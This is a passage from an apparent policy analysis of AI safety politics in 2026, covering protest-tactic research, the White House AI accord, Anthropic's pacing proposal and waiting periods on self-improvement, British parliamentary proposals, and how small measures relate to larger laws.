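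A list of signatories doesn't show how many people refused to sign, and those who signed may disagree widely. After Coxon's posts, Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, put the risk that AI kills everyone at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's estimate was above 10 per cent. Both could sign a statement that the risk is serious, but they might want very different laws.

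### Protest and radical flanks

Campaigners have long disagreed about whether far-reaching demands help moderate ones. One side argues that a call for a ban makes compulsory audits look like a compromise. The other argues that officials will associate audits with the protesters and reject them along with the ban. Leahy and Alfour take roughly the first position and Leicht the second.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a movement's radical groups affect support for its moderate ones in "Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions" (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers described the moderate group the same way to everyone and varied how radical the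 other group was.

Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

This finding is awkward for both sides of the AI debate. Someone who politely asks a committee for a ban on superintelligence has a radical agenda but moderate tactics, and the experiments give little reason to expect that this will either help or hurt the case for audits.

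In "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that actions such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the movement that used them. A radical group may therefore help its moderate allies while making itself and its own demand less popular. That trade-off could suit someone who wants audits, but probably not someone who wants a pause.

Evidence from a real protest suggests something similar. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. In a 2024 article they reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, had risen by less than three percentage points, and that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The researchers could not randomly assign people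 to hear about the protest, so other news may explain part of the change.

Among AI protest groups, PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations, while members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. The findings from the animal rights and climate experiments may not apply to either group, because many people already had opinions about those movements, and a bad first impression does more harm to a new one.

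Someone could run the same experiment on AI fairly cheaply. All participants would read the same description of an audit bill. One group would also read about a polite campaign for a ban, a second about activists who block offices in support of a ban, and a third about neither. Detecting a five-point change from 50 per cent support would take about 1,600 people in each group. The result would help replace guesses about whether advocacy for a pause makes an audit law more or less likely with evidence. However, the experiment would measure only public opinion, and Leicht's worry is about committee staff.

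### Why the credit is hard to assign

Everyone involved in the events of 2026 can argue that their own contribution was decisive. Coxon gave some of the credit to "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack, which he said had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, names Amodei's essay as the most immediate reason the debate broke through, but he also points to the break-in.

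Hawley's investigation of OpenAI is equally hard to attribute to a single event. He opened it on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Coxon resigned. He was investigating the break-in, but Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that he used the recent warnings of extinction to strengthen his case. The break-in may have been his reason to investigate, with Coxon's resignation making people more likely to pay attention.

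Exact dates can at least rule out some causes. Bernie Sanders announced a superintelligence ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts, so Coxon cannot have prompted it. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) wrongly places the announcement in the same week as the resignation. Alex Sobel presented his bill in the House of Commons on the day Coxon resigned, and a version of ControlAI's draft dates from May, before all three events. The campaign therefore deserves credit for having a text ready, though the break-in may have made Sobel and other MPs more willing to support it.

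Part of the difficulty is arithmetical and would remain even with perfect records. Suppose that the chance of Congress holding a hearing on a kill switch depends on a campaign and an incident as follows:

| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0% | 20% |
| Campaign | 5% | 60% |

If the incident is counted first, it adds 20 percentage points and the campaign adds another 40. If the campaign is counted first, it adds only 5 points and the incident adds 55. A campaigner who claims 40 points and a sceptic who allows 5 can therefore be using the same figures. Averaging the two orders gives the campaign 22.5 points and the incident 37.5. This divides the total fairly but does not show what would have happened without the campaign.

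A funder has an easier question, because she must decide before she knows whether an incident will occur. The campaign adds 5 percentage points without an incident and 40 with one, so if the chance of an incident is *q*, it adds 5(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, or 5 + 35*q*, points on average. If *q* is 20 per cent, the average is 12 points. These figures are invented, but they show why a campaign that achieves almost nothing in a quiet year may still have been worth funding, and why one that succeeds just after a disaster may have succeeded mostly because of the disaster.

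## Checking what becomes of an option once it is back

When an excluded option returns, its supporters often celebrate the announcement and stop watching. Officials then have months or years to turn it into something else. There are four main outcomes:

- Adoption: a binding rule does what the advocates asked for. The sign is that somebody has to behave differently because of it.
- Dilution: a milder measure takes the option's place, often under the same name. The sign is usually in the verbs and exceptions, as when "must obtain approval" becomes "may request advice".
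- Symbolic acceptance: officials endorse the option but attach no deadline, penalty or budget. One sign is that even the people who would lose most from it are happy to sign.
- Backlash: opponents organise against the option, and it ends up with less standing than before. The sign is a new rule or a new fund whose purpose is to stop it.

Symbolic acceptance is the hardest to recognise. The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a worried public often wants reassurance that the government has acted and goes quiet once it gets it, while organised interests keep bargaining over what the law does in practice. If he is right, symbolic acceptance can set an option back further than open rejection would, because the public stops pressing for it.

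Four checks help to show what has become of an option after its return. An official can compare the original demand with the final text and mark what is missing. She can find out who has the power to punish a breach, and whether the measure has money and staff. She can also list the options that are now accepted, because a measure that everyone accepts can displace others.

### The White House accord

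*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could watch training as well as test finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law made this difficult, since competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

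On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement.

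Amodei's first step survived in a weaker form, because an outside auditor can assess a company's controls without access close to an employee's. The companies also agreed to meet to set standards for safer systems, which was part of his second step. But the four layers include no limit on the rate of progress and no role for other countries.

Enforcement is weaker still. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single way of testing models. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise, as it has done over privacy policies, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". None of the four layers involves public money or government staff. The government's own testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super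 Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press (2026).

The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the steps are controls and audits, so a law codifying them would still contain no licence, pause or liability rule.

An executive order issued the same day may affect the short list more than the accord does. Business Standard reports that the order requires the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days (by 28 November). If that definition covers today's chatbots, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban products that people already use. Nobody has shown that the order was intended to have this effect, but anyone drafting a ban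 should now define the term in the bill.

So far the accord amounts to symbolic acceptance of the option. It would look more like adoption if, within the accord's first year, each company had named its auditor and at least one had published a finding that reflected badly on it.

### What Anthropic slowed down

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved from promises to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico describes pacing more strongly in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, reporting that development would stop once certain thresholds were passed. If that is accurate, pacing here is a conditional pause and needs its own entry in a record of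 standing.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds a better one with little or no human involvement. No one could use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models until a waiting period had passed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

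If a model must wait *w* days before it can help build its successor, a company can go through at most 365/*w* rounds of self-improvement in a year.

| Wait | Most rounds in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Developers currently take months to produce a substantially better model, so a 14-day wait is a small burden on Anthropic today. The wait is meant to protect against a sudden acceleration. It has two weaknesses. It limits the number of rounds but not how much a company gains in each, and it requires somebody to decide which research counts as safety work.

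Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Punto Informatico reports that six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, and that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company has also moved staff into safety and security and plans to move another 100, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

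The table compares pacing with the accord and with the stronger options that campaigners want.

| Option | Whom it binds | By what | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Anyone who develops it in the country concerned | Criminal law, if a bill passes | The Home Secretary in Britain, a new department in the United States |
| Pause, as in Senator Sanders's bill | Developers of advanced AI | Federal law, if the bill passes | The same new department |
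| Pacing, as Anthropic practises it | Anthropic (OpenAI has promised to match the evaluators and has taken its own steps to slow down) | Its own promises | METR, with the access that Anthropic allows |
| Pacing, as Amodei wants it enacted | Frontier developers | A federal law, so far only in outline | Auditors, embedded evaluators and an agency |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Their signatures | An auditor or evaluator that works with each company |

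At the start of December, the items in the first two rows bound nobody, and those in the third and fifth bound companies only as long as they chose to comply.

### The argument over pacing

Pacing delayed Anthropic by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is also asking for a law stricter than his company's own practice, with 60 days instead of 14. Someone trying to avoid regulation would probably ask Congress to codify the 14 days.

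Amodei also isn't asking for protection in return. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that federal law should set a minimum that states can add to, and that a company that complies with it should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Amodei also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Companies that want to head off regulation usually seek the opposite on each of these points.

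Critics can reply that Anthropic alone decides how long the delay lasts and when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. According to the Bulgarian site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, only weeks before announcing the hold on new releases. It also listed its shares that month, and they rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei published the second essay. A single day's rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company.

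The delay is also short compared with the time Amodei thinks is necessary. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays, and the other companies would have to slow down as well. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, although its chief executive had signed the accord. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not affect self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

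Zvi, a blogger who generally favours stronger rules, also finds that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. This detail is the most worth pursuing, since outsiders would need the evaluators to check everything else.

Freedom Bunker quotes the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes a similar point about OpenAI, which now supports mandatory rules and can afford expensive independent tests. But this objection is much stronger against rules that cover everyone, because a rule that applies only to frontier developers costs a small start-up nothing until the start-up reaches the frontier.

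Pacing can affect the short list of accepted options whether or not Amodei is sincere. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. A politician who wants to sound concerned can now support pacing and cite him against a pause. Zvi points out that Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included China. If he would, he objects to one version of a pause, and officials should not record that as an objection to every version.

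It will be easier to judge whether the companies are heading off regulation once Congress has a bill that includes a waiting period. Lobbying registers and letters to committees would then show whether Anthropic defended a 60-day wait when others proposed 20 days. The same check applies to OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, is among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that has campaigned against candidates who support AI safety laws.

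### Britain: a refusal, a report and a compact

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 11 September, asking him to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, so this was not a fringe group. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

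Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights then called for a single regulator that could impose sanctions, an option between a ban and the existing voluntary system. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee noted regulators could not test models before release or block dangerous ones. Sobel chairs the committee, so its report and his bill are not independent evidence of demand for new rules.

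The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is better evidence. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of four developers, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published its report on 18 November.

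The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, the seventh headed "Power to stop". The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. As described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator would be able to demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

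A power to pause training is much stronger than the voluntary commitments Britain relies on now, and close to the emergency power in Sobel's bill. The committee has endorsed the option, but the government has not. By convention, the government has about two months to reply, until mid-January 2027. If ministers welcome the report but announce only more funding for the Institute, they will have diluted the option.

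Burnham has already responded to the other half of the September letter. On 30 November he told senior MPs that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, and that he wanted members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. The Associated Press reports that he said he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development.

The signatories had asked for a "coalition of the willing", but Burnham has chosen the G20, which includes unwilling governments. Trump says that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". G20 statements are not treaties, and they normally require consensus, as do decisions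 in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. British diplomats could instead seek agreement without the United States, as the other members did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the meeting. A compact without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, but it could commit the remaining members to inspections on their own territory.

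A reader can check whether the draft compact provides for a body that inspects data centres, a budget for that body and a deadline for members to change their laws. Without these, the compact will be symbolic, no matter how many leaders sign it.

### The incoming Congress

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in the NBC exit poll had said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would mean 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

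Those numbers favour measures that some Republicans already support. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules, with a "kill switch" that some members want. Neither Sanders's ban nor a halt to all frontier development is among them, though the campaign group Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure effort for a halt in December. The need for Republican votes helps show which measures can pass, but not which would work, so anyone judging the new short list should ask why a halt is missing.

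Democrats also disagree about which committees in Congress should handle AI. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

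A select committee could itself be a symbolic measure. The House's 2019 select committee on climate change could hold hearings and publish recommendations but could not approve bills. If Jeffries announces a similar committee for AI, readers can start with the resolution that creates it, to see whether the committee can send legislation to the floor and how many staff it can hire.

House Democrats already have a five-member commission on AI. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, which draws on an investigation by The Lever, reports that the commission's members have received unusually large sums from AI companies' political funds, executives and investors. One member, Zoe Lofgren, is in line to chair the House Science Committee. The donations are a reason to read the commission's proposals closely, but they do not reliably predict what it will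 propose. Leading the Future endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair, in April, and in November he introduced the bill that would require government review before release. Ted Lieu, another member, introduced the kill-switch bill in July.

### Small measures and large ones

Advocates have long disagreed about whether to accept a small measure. It may lead to larger ones by creating inspectors, definitions and a habit of compliance, or replace them by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

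Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested this with American antismoking laws in "Bottom-Up Federalism" (2006). They studied whether city laws made a state more likely to pass its own, which they called a snowball effect, or less likely, which they called a pressure valve effect. They looked at laws between 1975 and 2000 that restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes.

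Local laws made a state law more likely where the state legislature was professional, with long sessions and plenty of staff, and where health groups were strong. They made a state law less likely where legislators had less capacity and health groups were weak, apparently because the local laws relieved the pressure to act. Cities did not adopt these laws at random, so some other difference between the states may explain part of the pattern.

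Tobacco companies understood that one strong law could lead to others, so they supported weak state laws that prohibited cities from passing stronger ones. By the late 1990s about thirty states had such laws. Congress had done something similar in 1965, when it required a mild warning on cigarette packets but prevented the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. Congress did not ban cigarette advertising on television and radio until 1970.

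AI law offers fewer cases, and their outcomes differ. Voluntary promises have a poor record of leading to national laws. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release. More than two years later, Congress had still passed no law requiring safety tests, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 and still depends on the developers' cooperation. A prediction that the White House accord will become law by itself therefore needs a reason why it would do better than these arrangements.

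Binding state laws have done more to shape federal proposals. California's SB 53 turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and members of Congress copied those duties into draft bills and added audits. Nat Purser, whose organisation campaigns for compulsory audits, told Associated Press that state laws were increasing the pressure on Congress and made a federal deal more likely. She has an interest in saying so, but the federal drafts support her claim. California also meets the conditions for a snowball effect, in which state laws make federal action more likely, since it has one of the most professional legislatures in the country and many active campaigners.

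Copied measures may have no force. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document for SB 53 and keeps another for its own use. If companies treat the legal version as paperwork, a small measure could change little while giving legislators the impression of progress.

State laws have also provoked a backlash. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended Trump's order against state AI rules before a House committee. He argued that a patchwork of laws favours "deep-pocketed" companies that can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). According to Truthout, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress in the summer. The House had voted for a moratorium on state laws four months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have started the campaign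 against them.

The tobacco laws are a reason to read the clause on state powers first in a federal AI bill. In the FRONTIER Act, that clause determines whether California could still require stricter audits than Congress does. Representative Trahan is rewriting it, along with other parts of the bill.
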